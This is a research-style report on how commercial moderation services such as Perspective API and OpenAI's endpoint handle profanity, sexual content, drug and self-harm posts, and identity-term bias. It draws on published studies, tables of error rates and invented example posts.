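A service can detect swearing and sexual language accurately and still be poor at detecting harm. People swear when they attack someone, but also when they are pleased, tired or joking. Sexual posts range from pornography to questions about a medical problem. Perspective API's F1 scores of 89.0 for profanity and 81.0 for sexual content are therefore weak evidence that it can identify the posts a moderator would want to remove.

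### Why these two categories score highest

Antypas and colleagues calculated which words are most characteristic of each X-Sensitive category, or much more common there than in the whole dataset. The top five for profanity include "fucking", "shit" and "bitch", and the top five for sexual content are "cock", "pussy", "dick", "horny" and "cum". A classifier can do well in both categories by learning a fairly short list of words and their variant spellings.

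The list can be short because people reuse the same few swear words. In *Why Swear?*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) studied 7,800 tweets by American users, each with at least one vulgar word. Five words ("shit", "hell", "fuck", "ass" and "bitch") made up 54% of the 8,524 vulgar words in those tweets.

A category can have a distinctive vocabulary and still be hard to detect. "Suicide" is one of the most characteristic words of self-harm posts, yet services do badly on those posts. Profanity is easier to detect because of how it is defined. X-Sensitive counts a swear word as profanity even when it isn't aimed at anyone, so the word alone justifies the label. But a tweet that merely mentions drugs doesn't belong in the drugs category.

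The number of training examples doesn't explain the pattern either. Conflictual language is nearly twice as common in X-Sensitive as sexual content, but the best fine-tuned model scored 61.7 on it and 85.8 on sexual content. Profanity and sexual content had the two highest scores among the sensitive categories in all eleven of the team's tests of fine-tuned and prompted models. Conflictual language is harder to detect partly because it shares its vocabulary with harmless posts. For example, "fucking" is also among its most characteristic words.

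### Finding swear words and judging abuse

Even a perfect profanity detector would make errors if used to detect abuse. Of three invented posts, it would correctly flag "Fuck off, nobody wants you here", which is an attack. It would also flag "Fuck off, you got the job??", which expresses a friend's delight, and it would miss "Everyone here would be happier if you left", which is an attack without a swear word.

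In the tweets that Holgate and colleagues studied, friendly or neutral swearing was much more common than hostile swearing. They had seven people label the purpose of each vulgar word. Only 15.2% of the words expressed aggression, while 29.8% added emphasis and 24.8% expressed emotion. Most of the others were just a manner of speaking. Aggression accounted for 58% of the uses of "bitch" but only 5% of the uses of "shit".

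Whether a post seems abusive also depends on the conversation around it. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding messages. They called 18% of the tweets abusive in isolation and 10% abusive in context. Tweets with swear words were more likely to look abusive in isolation, and often looked harmless in context. Perspective scores each text in isolation, so it would make many of these mistakes even if it perfectly matched human judgments of single tweets.

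### Surge AI's test of Perspective

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, ran the best-known test of Perspective on friendly swearing. Its staff collected 500 non-toxic and 500 toxic real social media posts, all containing profanity. Perspective's toxicity score was above 0.9 for 61% of the non-toxic posts and 87% of the toxic ones.

One of the company's examples, "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!", scored 0.93. A version with "Holy cow" and no "fucking" scored 0.25. High scores like the first are errors by Jigsaw's own standard, since it told annotators not to count profanity used in a positive way as toxic.

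The write-up is undated, but the test probably took place in 2022. In *Free Toxicity Dataset (September 2022)*, Heiner (2022) mentions that Surge AI had released a toxicity dataset earlier that year. Jigsaw replaced Perspective's model that year, so the test may have used the older one.

The table applies the rates of 61% and 87% to 1,000 posts with profanity, assuming a moderator removes every post that scores above 0.9. It covers an equal mix of friendly and abusive posts, a mix of nine friendly posts to each abusive one, and a mix with the 15.2% share of aggression that Holgate and colleagues measured. The last case treats each vulgar word as one post.

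| Friendly and abusive posts | Friendly posts removed | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts missed | Share of removals that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 305 | 435 | 65 | 41% |
| 848 and 152 | 517 | 132 | 20 | 80% |
| 900 and 100 | 549 | 87 | 13 | 86% |

If nine profane posts are friendly for each one that is abusive, the moderator removes about six friendly posts for every abusive post it removes. Its precision is 14%, compared with 10% for choosing profane posts at random. The gain is small because a score above 0.9 multiplies the odds that a profane post is abusive by only 0.87/0.61, or about 1.4.

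These figures apply only to posts that contain profanity. Most posts contain none, so the false positive rate over a whole stream would be far lower than 61%. Surge AI also chose its examples instead of sampling at random. In the notes to what appears to be the same dataset, it says its team picked comments they "personally found toxic" without a strict definition. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that bad labels produce bad models.

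### Academic tests of the same problem

Academic studies support the main finding. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments, with five people rating each one. Two thirds of the comments came from Twitter and the rest from Reddit and the message board 4chan. The team, which included Google researchers, counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

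By this measure, only 51% of comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above were toxic, and 37% of those scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The team oversampled high-scoring comments, but that doesn't distort these percentages because each covers a single score range.

The team then read the 100 comments that Perspective had overrated most. In 82 of them, the cause was profanity that the raters did not find toxic. For example, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater considered it harmless. The study's precision figure of 51% is well above the 14% and 20% implied by the last two rows of the table, probably because it covered a much broader set of comments than Surge AI's study did.

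The problem persisted in the model that Jigsaw released in 2022. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on 250 sentences they had written. The model gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words. Perspective's toxicity scores averaged only 0.22 for sentences that were sexual harassment without explicit words, such as a remark that a woman would look even better with her dress off. The three researchers' own ratings of these sentences averaged 0.80.

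Piedras and colleagues designed the sentences to expose weaknesses and kept most of the harassment examples only if Perspective scored them below 0.5. Their results therefore show that both kinds of error exist, but not how often they occur in real posts.

Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, has the same weakness. Its makers acknowledge in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that insults or profanity almost always produce a high score, whatever the author's intent. The model gave a toxicity score of 99.7% to a sentence about being tired of writing a "stupid essay".

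An experiment on Twitch, the live-streaming site, gives more direct evidence that some tools depend on particular words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent hateful messages through AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter, which let through up to 94% of them on some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, AutoMod blocked all of them. The messages were already hateful without the slurs, so the slurs must have triggered the blocking.

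Newer general language models are better at following written rules, but they also detect offensive wording more easily than harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues asked models to judge X-Sensitive tweets by one criterion at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90% of the tweets with prominent offensive wording but only 30% of those with harmful intent. GPT-5.2 found 89% and 38%. The labels used to score the models came from rules applied to another model's ratings, so they are less reliable than human labels. In a check on 200 texts from four datasets, however, the majority judgment of five people matched those labels 82% of the time for wording and 84% for intent.

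### A children's service and an adult forum

Whether flagging friendly swearing is an error depends on the customer. A service for young children may want no swearing at all, so removing "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" would be correct. Perspective's profanity attribute suits such a service better than its toxicity attribute because it is meant to detect the words themselves.

OpenAI's endpoint has no profanity category, so the operator would have to add a word list or a second service. The second service could be Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, which has a category for "obscene or vulgar language" and, unlike Perspective, is not about to close.

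A message can endanger a child without containing profanity or sexual language. In one sentence by Piedras and colleagues, the speaker offers to keep the reader's secret in return for obedience. Perspective gave this sentence a toxicity score of 0.12. A children's service that filters only swearing would let such a message through.

For an adult forum that allows swearing, the lack of a profanity category is an advantage, since none of OpenAI's category definitions cover friendly swearing. A swear word could still raise the harassment score, though, so the forum would have to test how often that happens on friendly posts.

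If the forum uses Perspective, it should not remove posts based on the toxicity score alone. Surge AI considers the score suitable for a first pass, with people making the final decisions. Kumar and colleagues recommend using it to rank posts or inform moderators rather than to filter posts outright.

### What counts as sexual content

The services define sexual content differently. Perspective's "sexually explicit" attribute covers any reference to sexual acts or body parts, whereas OpenAI's category covers only content that is "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, and it exempts sex education and wellness. X-Sensitive's broad category, drawn from platforms' guidelines, leaves a lot to the annotators' judgement.

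The table applies these definitions to four invented posts. It shows how a careful reader might interpret each definition, and the services' actual scores could differ.

| Post | Perspective | OpenAI | X-Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke: "my sex life is so dead it has its own museum" | Yes, it refers to sex | No, it isn't meant to arouse | Unclear |
| Health question: "sex has hurt since i had the baby, should i see a doctor" | Yes, it refers to sex | No, it concerns wellness | Unclear |
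| Advertisement: "in leeds til sunday, outcalls only, dm for rates 💋" | Probably not, since it names no act or body part | Yes, it promotes sexual services | Probably, and perhaps spam too |
| Emoji innuendo: "come over later 🍆💦" | Probably, if emoji count as references | Depends on the purpose | Probably |

Under Perspective's definition, a moderator would flag the new mother's health question and probably leave the escort's advertisement alone. Under OpenAI's definition, the moderator would allow the question and flag the advertisement. But OpenAI's model has to infer the purpose of a post from its text, and "outcalls" indicates that purpose only to someone who knows the word means visits to a client's home or hotel.

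Emoji matter because they are common in sexual posts. Antypas and colleagues counted an average of 0.66 per sexual tweet, compared with 0.37 across X-Sensitive. Perspective scores innuendo under a separate attribute, flirtation, so a customer who requests only "sexually explicit" might miss the fourth post. Hive, another commercial service, counts emoji that commonly stand for body parts or sexual acts as explicit mentions, according to its *Text Moderation* documentation. It also sorts sexual text into levels, so a description of a sex toy ranks below a description of someone using it.

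None of these definitions will match every platform's rules. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an age-restricted adult site, which could reasonably allow legal sexual content while blocking illegal or exploitative material. Perspective's attribute doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's separate category for sexual content involving minors covers an important part of this distinction, but it wouldn't identify a post that shares an adult's private sexual messages without consent.

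### Measured errors on sexual posts

When a classifier and a test set use different definitions of harm, the difference can look like classifier error. OpenAI's moderation test set has a "non-harmful" label on a tweet by someone who plans to exercise, go home and masturbate. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, a 2025 study of safety monitoring, classifiers trained on a different safety dataset labelled the tweet harmful. The study calls the "harmful" label reasonable, even though it lowers the classifiers' F1 scores on OpenAI's test.

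The same thing may have happened on X-Sensitive, where Perspective's F1 for sexual content was eight points higher than OpenAI's. If annotators labelled a joke about sex as sexual content, OpenAI's model would be marked wrong for a result that fits OpenAI's own definition. Perspective's errors would include missed advertisements that had no explicit words. The F1 score for the category doesn't show how many errors of each kind there were.

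There is little direct evidence on posts about sexual health or sex work. Antypas and colleagues report only one score per service for all sexual tweets. Kumar and colleagues reviewed comments that Perspective had underrated most and found that 11% were adult content, but they were measuring toxicity and did not count sex-work posts separately. A sexual-health forum would need to label a sample of its own posts to find out how many legitimate questions a service would block.

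## Why are posts about drugs and self-harm missed?

Some moderation services miss posts about drugs and self-harm because they have no category for them. Others have a category but apply it badly or define it differently than the customer does. For drugs, the main problem is the missing category. For self-harm, both problems occur. Perspective API has no self-harm category, while OpenAI's endpoint has three but reached an F1 of only 46.3 on X-Sensitive.

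A customer can often improve detection in a weak category by changing its threshold, but this doesn't help if the service has no category for the content.

### Which services have the categories

The table covers seven commercial services. The entries for Amazon Comprehend come from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and the entries for the other two new services come from Microsoft and from Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*.

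| Service | Drugs | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | None | None |
| OpenAI's endpoint | None, though "illicit" covers advice on illegal acts | Three categories |
| Google Cloud | "Illicit Drugs" | Only as part of "Death, Harm & Tragedy" |
| Hive | Yes, in beta, with four levels | Yes, in beta, yes or no |
| Mistral | None, though "Criminal" covers illegal activities in general | Yes |
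| Microsoft | None | Yes, with four severity levels |
| Amazon Comprehend | None | None |

Only Google Cloud and Hive have a category specifically for drugs, and neither company's documentation gives accuracy figures for it. Google Cloud tells customers not to depend on its scores for accuracy and to test their own thresholds. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits how five commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, handle hate speech, so it doesn't show how well Google's drug category works on posts.

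Mistral's "Criminal" category covers content that describes or promotes illegal activities. It should apply to many drug sales, but it would group them with fraud and burglary. Cannabis is also legal in some places, and a short post rarely reveals where its author lives.

### What counts as a drug post

X-Sensitive's drugs label covers posts that promote, glorify, sell or seek drugs, and Antypas and colleagues' annotation guidelines exclude posts that are "merely talking about drugs".

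OpenAI's "illicit" category covers only advice or instructions, while Google Cloud's drug category covers the whole topic, including drug paraphernalia and medicinal marijuana. Hive sorts posts into levels, from 0 (no mention of drugs) to 3 (trading drugs or encouraging others to use them).

The table applies these definitions to five invented tweets, again as a careful reader might interpret them.

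| Tweet | X-Sensitive | OpenAI, "illicit" | Google Cloud | Hive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fresh weed in, 20 a bag, dm me" | Yes, it offers drugs for sale | No, it gives no advice | Yes | Level 3 |
| "everyone should try shrooms once in their life" | Yes, it encourages use | Probably not, since it gives no instructions | Yes | Level 3 |
| "how to get edibles through airport security, a thread" | Unclear | Yes, it offers advice on an illegal act | Yes | Level 2 or 3 |
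| "fentanyl deaths fell again last year, new figures show" | No, it only discusses drugs | No | Yes | Level 1 |
| "two years off coke today 🎉" | No, it is about recovery | No | Yes | Probably level 1 |

Perspective has no drug score. OpenAI built its "illicit" category to catch instructions, which matter more in a chatbot's answers than in tweets. Even if applied perfectly, the category would miss both tweets that clearly belong in X-Sensitive's drug category, so it is little help to a customer looking for dealers or posts that glorify drugs.

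Google Cloud's category has the opposite weakness. It would flag the dealer's post, but also the news report and the post celebrating two years without cocaine. On a forum for people in recovery, it could flag nearly every post.

Hive's levels come closest to X-Sensitive's definition but don't match it exactly. A request for information about where to get drugs is level 3, while "Do you have any weed on you?" is one of Hive's examples of level 2. X-Sensitive counts both as attempts to get drugs. A customer who wants to flag both must include level 2, which also covers people reminiscing about past drug use.

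### Slang and the limits of a word list

An operator whose service has no drug category could add a list of drug words. This only partly works because some drug words, such as "snow", also have everyday meanings. Antypas and colleagues removed "snow" from their search terms.

If one in 200 tweets containing the word "snow" referred to cocaine, a filter that flagged the word would raise 199 false alarms for each drug post it found. If the word weren't on its list, the filter would miss every post that used "snow" and no other listed drug term. The filter makes these errors because it ignores the words around "snow". People need those words to tell that "anyone got snow for friday? can pay cash" is about cocaine and "anyone got snow yet? none here in leeds" is about the weather, and they usually can.

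Hive's documentation describes how its classifier should handle words that can refer to drugs. "Her shoes are dope" belongs at level 0, as does a question about whether the coke was cold enough from someone who had put it in the fridge. If the context is unclear, a word such as "coke" belongs at level 1. These rules are sensible, but they don't show how often the classifier follows them.

X-Sensitive is also less likely to include posts by dealers who write only in code. The five most characteristic words of its drug tweets are "drug", "weed", "cbd", "thc" and "mushroom", which are mostly plain names. Even on these comparatively open posts, the best F1 score in the study was 64.9, from the general language model GPT-4o with instructions but no examples. Adding a drug category to a service would therefore help, but probably wouldn't make drug detection as reliable as profanity detection.

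### The recall ceiling

A service catches a post whose only label is an uncovered category only by accident. This limits its recall over all sensitive posts, however accurate its existing categories are. If a service found every post in the categories it covers and flagged nothing else, its recall would equal the share of sensitive posts with at least one covered label. This share is the service's recall ceiling.

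X-Sensitive's category shares give bounds on this ceiling. The calculation for OpenAI has three steps:

1. Antypas and colleagues matched OpenAI's categories to conflictual language, sexual content and self-harm, which make up 17.3%, 9.7% and 3.0% of all tweets.
2. Even if no tweet had more than one of these labels, only 30.0% of tweets would have a covered label. But 48.8% of tweets are sensitive.
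3. At least 18.8% of all tweets are therefore sensitive but have only uncovered labels. This is 18.8/48.8, or about 38%, of the sensitive tweets.

Perspective does not cover drugs, which appear in 3.9% of all tweets, or self-harm, which appears in 3.0%. At most 6.9% of all tweets can have only these labels, which is about 14% of the 48.8% that are sensitive. The share is lower if some of these tweets also contain other sensitive content, such as swearing.

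| | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered categories | Drugs, self-harm | Profanity, drugs, spam |
| Sensitive tweets with only uncovered labels | At most 14% | At least 38% |
| Recall ceiling | At least 86% | At most 62% |

An exact figure would require counting the labels of individual tweets, which Antypas and colleagues have released. Most of OpenAI's gap comes from profanity, which won't matter to a customer who allows swearing. Perspective's high overall ceiling doesn't help someone looking for drug posts, because both services have a ceiling of zero for that category.

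A service's recall can exceed its ceiling if it accidentally catches posts outside the categories it covers. If OpenAI's recall on X-Sensitive was 68%, the higher of the two estimates given earlier, at least 9% of its correct flags were on tweets whose labels all fell outside its categories. Many of these were probably profane tweets that the model misclassified as harassment.

Such catches are of little use for finding drug posts, since Perspective might flag a dealer who swears and miss a polite one. Lowering the threshold would flag more drug posts, but also many more posts about football and the weather, because a profanity or toxicity score isn't designed to separate drug posts from harmless ones.

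The same limit appears outside social media. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. OpenAI's endpoint flagged only 9% of the counsellors' responses that annotators considered toxic or inappropriate. It has no category for bad counselling, so a dismissive reply to a distressed client can easily fall outside all of its categories. The 9% figure doesn't measure the endpoint's recall on self-harm.

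### What services mean by self-harm

Services with a self-harm category don't all define it the same way. X-Sensitive's category covers posts that depict, promote or glorify harm to oneself. Microsoft includes any language about physical actions meant to injure or kill oneself. Mistral's definition includes plans, statements of intent and slang. Unity, which makes video game software, uses "self-harm" for messages that urge other users to hurt themselves, so a message in which a player confides suicidal thoughts would not fit its definition.

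OpenAI has a general self-harm category and separate categories for statements of intent and for instructions. Encouragement to self-harm falls under both the general and instructions categories.

This division is useful because posts about self-harm need very different responses. The next table compares five kinds of post, using invented tweets as examples of the first four and a description for the last.

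| Kind of post | Example | X-Sensitive | OpenAI | Hive's self-harm category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "i keep thinking about ending my life and nobody knows" | Unclear | Probably, as self-harm/intent | Probably not, since it states no plan |
| Help-seeking | "is there a helpline you can text? i'm not ok tonight" | No | Probably not | No |
| Recovery talk | "a year since my attempt. still here and glad of it" | Unclear | Probably not | No, past attempts are exempt |
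| Hyperbole | "this spreadsheet makes me want to die lol" | No | No | No |
| Promotion | A post that praises an eating disorder and urges others to copy it | Yes | Yes, as self-harm and perhaps self-harm/instructions | Yes |

Hyperbolic posts need no response. Posts about recovery should usually stay up, since they may encourage others and their authors are not asking for anything. Someone who asks for a helpline needs the number quickly, and deleting the post would be about the worst response. Platforms should remove posts that promote drugs or self-harm, and ideally offer support to the author, who may be ill too.

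Disclosure is the hardest case because the right response depends on how serious the danger is. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) sets out how clinicians adjust their response. Passive thoughts of death call for direct engagement, a safety plan and follow-up. If the person is considering a method or has access to one, clinicians should assess them promptly and help limit that access. A recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. A platform can't carry out a psychiatric assessment, but it can decide whether to show crisis resources, alert trained staff or contact emergency services.

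Krishnan and colleagues warn that too strong a response can also do harm, by leading to unwarranted involuntary assessments and discouraging people from seeking help again. Of these five kinds of post, only promotion is therefore suited to automatic deletion. An operator could use OpenAI's categories to send posts with a high intent score to trained staff and consider removing those with a high instructions score.

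Hive's bullying category includes, at level 1, posts by people who are seriously considering suicide, so an operator who checks only the self-harm score could miss the first tweet in the table even if Hive's classifier followed its definitions perfectly. Google Cloud's "Death, Harm & Tragedy" category is so broad that a high score could mean a suicidal user or a report of a plane crash.

### Why near misses are hard

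In X-Sensitive, the most characteristic words of self-harm tweets are "suicide", "suicidal", "attempt", "commit" and "ideation", while those of harmless tweets include "mental", "triggering" and "depression". Both groups contain many posts about mental health, so a moderation service can't tell them apart by subject alone.

This largely results from how Antypas and colleagues collected the tweets, but real platforms have the same problem on a smaller scale. People describe films as depressing, mourn relatives who died by suicide and share advice about therapy. A classifier has to separate these posts from others that contain many of the same words.

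Because self-harm posts are rare, even a low false positive rate can lower F1 substantially. Suppose a test set has 2,000 tweets, of which 60 concern self-harm. If a service finds 40 of the 60 and wrongly flags 73 of the other 1,940, its false positive rate is under 4%. Its F1 is 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 73), or 46%, about the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI may have made a different mix of errors, but the example shows that a service can score this low while wrongly flagging only a small share of harmless posts.

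Clinicians and campaigners use the term "suicidal ideation" more than people in crisis do, so the prominence of "ideation" also suggests that X-Sensitive's self-harm category may include a fair number of tweets that discuss suicide in general. OpenAI's definitions wouldn't cover all of these tweets, so part of OpenAI's low score could be due to the difference in definitions.

### An early benchmark with very low recall

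*DeTexD* (Yavnyi, Sliusarenko and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower recall than anything implied by X-Sensitive, but it measures something broader than self-harm. The paper introduced a benchmark from Grammarly for "delicate text", defined as emotionally charged or potentially triggering text that could lead to harm if someone engages with it. Its topics include mental health, medicine, religion, politics and drug abuse.

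Three expert linguists labelled 1,023 paragraphs from news sites and forums, including a mental health forum and the extremist site Stormfront. They first decided whether each paragraph was delicate, then rated its risk from 1 to 5. Only paragraphs rated 3 or higher counted as delicate in the tests.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 91.3% | 18.7% | 31.1 |
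| OpenAI's older content filter | 55.0% | 64.0% | 58.9 |
| Perspective | 77.2% | 29.2% | 42.3 |
| Grammarly's own model | 81.4% | 78.3% | 79.8 |

The endpoint wrongly flagged only six paragraphs. Its precision was 91.3%, so it correctly flagged about 63, and it missed more than 270. Yavnyi and colleagues attribute most of the misses to medical and mental health topics, although the endpoint also missed some sexual content.

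Many of these misses come from the definition of high-risk text. One high-risk example discusses a panic attack and a problem with new pills but contains no self-harm, so OpenAI's endpoint would not be expected to flag it. Grammarly's model had a large advantage because the team trained it on 40,000 other paragraphs labelled the same way.

How many posts a classifier misses also depends on its threshold. Adjusting the threshold of one version of HateBERT, an abuse classifier, raised its recall from 11.6% to 70.2% but lowered its precision from 86.7% to 57.0%. The team reports no such adjustment for OpenAI's endpoint, which might also have found many more delicate paragraphs at a lower threshold.

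These results describe the service as it was in 2023, before OpenAI released its current model, and include no separate figure for self-harm. But they show how little a cautious service may find when a customer's definition of sensitive content is much broader than the service's.

### Recent tests on suicide memes

Researchers have tested OpenAI's newer model on two collections of posts about suicide. Both studies show which posts are difficult for the model, though neither measures ordinary detection accuracy.

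*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,049 memes from a Reddit community dedicated to jokes about suicide. Annotators with backgrounds in psychology and computing rated the severity of the suicidal content on an adapted clinical scale. The study then tested OpenAI's endpoint, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 3 on the memes. The table shows how often each system flagged a meme specifically for self-harm.

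| Severity | OpenAI | Azure | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to be dead | 24% | 27% | 31% |
| Suicidal ideation | 48% | 62% | 39% |
| Planning | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| Attempt | 58% | 66% | 43% |
| Death | 50% | 63% | 33% |

OpenAI flagged about half of the memes that depicted planning and a quarter of those that expressed a wish to be dead. The lower rate may be partly intentional, since OpenAI's categories concern acts of self-harm and a wish to be dead involves no act. That doesn't explain why it didn't flag about half of the planning memes.

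Humour is one possible reason. Most of the memes use irony, metaphor or wordplay, and Azure tended to give those memes lower self-harm scores than literal memes of the same severity. Tweets are often ironic too, but they don't always come with a picture that changes their meaning.

These percentages don't measure recall, because Chen and colleagues did not label which memes were harmful. A moderator might reasonably leave up a dark joke that helps its author cope. The flags on memes with a severity of "none" aren't necessarily false alarms either, because every meme came from a community about suicide.

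### Recent tests on posts by people in crisis

Krishnan and colleagues asked whether OpenAI's endpoint can distinguish levels of danger. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support community, over one week in May 2026. A psychiatrist on the team assigned each post to one of four levels:

- "Indicator" means no clear personal risk, as in a post by someone worried about a friend.
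- "Ideation" means passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress.
- "Behavior" means active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method.
- "Attempt" means a past or imminent attempt, or another immediate danger.

The endpoint doesn't return these levels, so the team used its own thresholds to convert the endpoint's self-harm scores into them. In the better of two versions, the endpoint reached an F1 of 0.860, on a scale of 0 to 1, for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. Its macro F1 over all four levels was only 0.395. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model that the team gave written clinical criteria, reached 0.562.

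The F1 of 0.860 is barely higher than the 0.858 scored by a simple word-frequency model trained on other posts from the same collection. Calling every post high-risk would score 0.79, because the two higher levels contain 335 of the 516 posts. The 0.860 also doesn't measure detection, because every post in the collection comes from the support community.

The endpoint's main error was rating posts as more severe than they were. It put 69 of the 123 "Behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "Ideation" posts in the "Attempt" level. If an operator treated each of these as an emergency, staff would soon have too many alerts to handle. The scores tended to rise with severity, but they overlapped so much that no fixed thresholds could cleanly separate neighbouring levels.

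The comparison with the endpoint gives Claude Haiku 4.5 an advantage, because the psychiatrist who labelled all the posts also wrote the model's instructions and included the rules behind the labels. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 posts and never differed from the original label by more than one level, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The team also chose the endpoint's thresholds by looking at its scores on the test posts, and better thresholds might have improved its result.

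A second test, on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, may be more relevant to tweets because its texts were short. Of these sentences, 180 expressed happiness, sadness, anger or no particular emotion, and did not mention suicide. The endpoint's F1 for identifying high-risk sentences fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, which Krishnan and colleagues attribute to the endpoint overestimating the danger of lower-risk sentences.

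That can't be the whole explanation. A third of the sentences were high-risk, so labelling every sentence high-risk would give an F1 of 0.50. The endpoint scored lower, so it must also have missed some high-risk sentences. The sentences were cleaner than real tweets, with none of the slang or irony, yet thresholds that worked tolerably on long Reddit posts did badly on them. An operator who wants to find people in danger on a site with short posts would therefore need to set thresholds using posts from that site, including enough harmless ones to count the false alarms.

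## Whose ordinary speech is wrongly flagged, and whose abuse is missed?

Moderation services often flag harmless posts by or about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people because those posts contain words that also appear in attacks on these groups. The same services miss many attacks that don't contain such words. Both errors occur because the services rely heavily on slurs and on identity terms, which are words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

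The most detailed evidence comes from *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of how five commercial services handle hate speech. Between March and August 2024, the auditors sent more than five million queries to Perspective API, OpenAI's endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They measured error rates, swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, and estimated how much each word contributed to the score.

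### Error rates on four datasets

The auditors used four public datasets. Civil Comments contains comments averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains social media posts of about 19 words. SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, focuses on stereotypes and implied insults in real posts. ToxiGen also focuses on implicit hate, but a language model wrote part of it.

Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

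| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 (probably misprinted) |
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |

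Perspective wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain but only 3.3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments. OpenAI's rates were 41.1% and 17.1%. Length may explain part of the gap, since a longer comment gives a classifier more context. But Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective's models were probably trained on similar text. The auditors also kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed many hard cases. Perspective's false positive rate on short posts like those in HateXplain is therefore likely to be far above 3.3%.

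On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences. The published figure for OpenAI is 33.2%, but it conflicts with OpenAI's other reported results. In a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. If OpenAI missed 33.2% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, its accuracy would be 80.6%, but the audit reports 70.3%.

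*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, gives OpenAI a false negative rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 33.2% on the same dataset. The second figure may have a misplaced decimal point, since a rate of 3.32% would produce exactly the published accuracy of 70.3%. OpenAI therefore probably missed more than half of the implicit hate, though less than Perspective did.

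Perspective ranked the ToxiGen sentences better than its miss rate suggests. It scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 82.9% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. A later section covers how to choose a threshold.

### Differences between groups

The auditors repeated these tests for texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. The services tended to raise more false alarms on texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. They missed more hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

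The next table shows how well Perspective and OpenAI ranked texts about five of the groups. For each group, the auditors mixed texts about it with an equal number from the whole dataset. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of one hateful and one harmless text in which the service ranked the hateful text higher, so 50 is no better than chance.

| Group | Perspective: Civil Comments | Perspective: HateXplain | Perspective: ToxiGen | OpenAI: Civil Comments | OpenAI: HateXplain | OpenAI: ToxiGen |
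|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 88 | 87 |
| Female | 94 | 89 | 90 | 79 | 86 | 82 |
| Jewish | 93 | 90 | 81 | 77 | 93 | 86 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 86 | 89 | 73 | 72 | 95 | 86 |
| Muslim | 89 | 90 | 86 | 74 | 93 | 85 |

No group gets the worst results on every dataset. OpenAI did worst on LGBTQIA+ texts in Civil Comments and best on them in HateXplain. A platform therefore can't use one dataset's results to predict which of its users' posts a service will moderate worst.

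Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, though only half are hateful. This may be partly because Google's categories include topics such as "Religion & Belief". If the auditors counted a high score in that category as hate, a neutral sentence about Judaism would be a false positive even when the service had categorized it correctly. However, they report that the false positive rate stayed high when they chose different categories.

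### Swapping one word

Error rates can differ between groups simply because a dataset has harder texts about one of them. To avoid this problem, the auditors took a sentence and changed only the identity term. They paired 34 terms for minority groups and women with counterparts such as "straight", "Christian" and "man", and calculated

difference = score with the counterpart − score with the original term.

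A negative difference means the original term raises the score. "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun", a difference of −0.06. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, a difference of +0.12.

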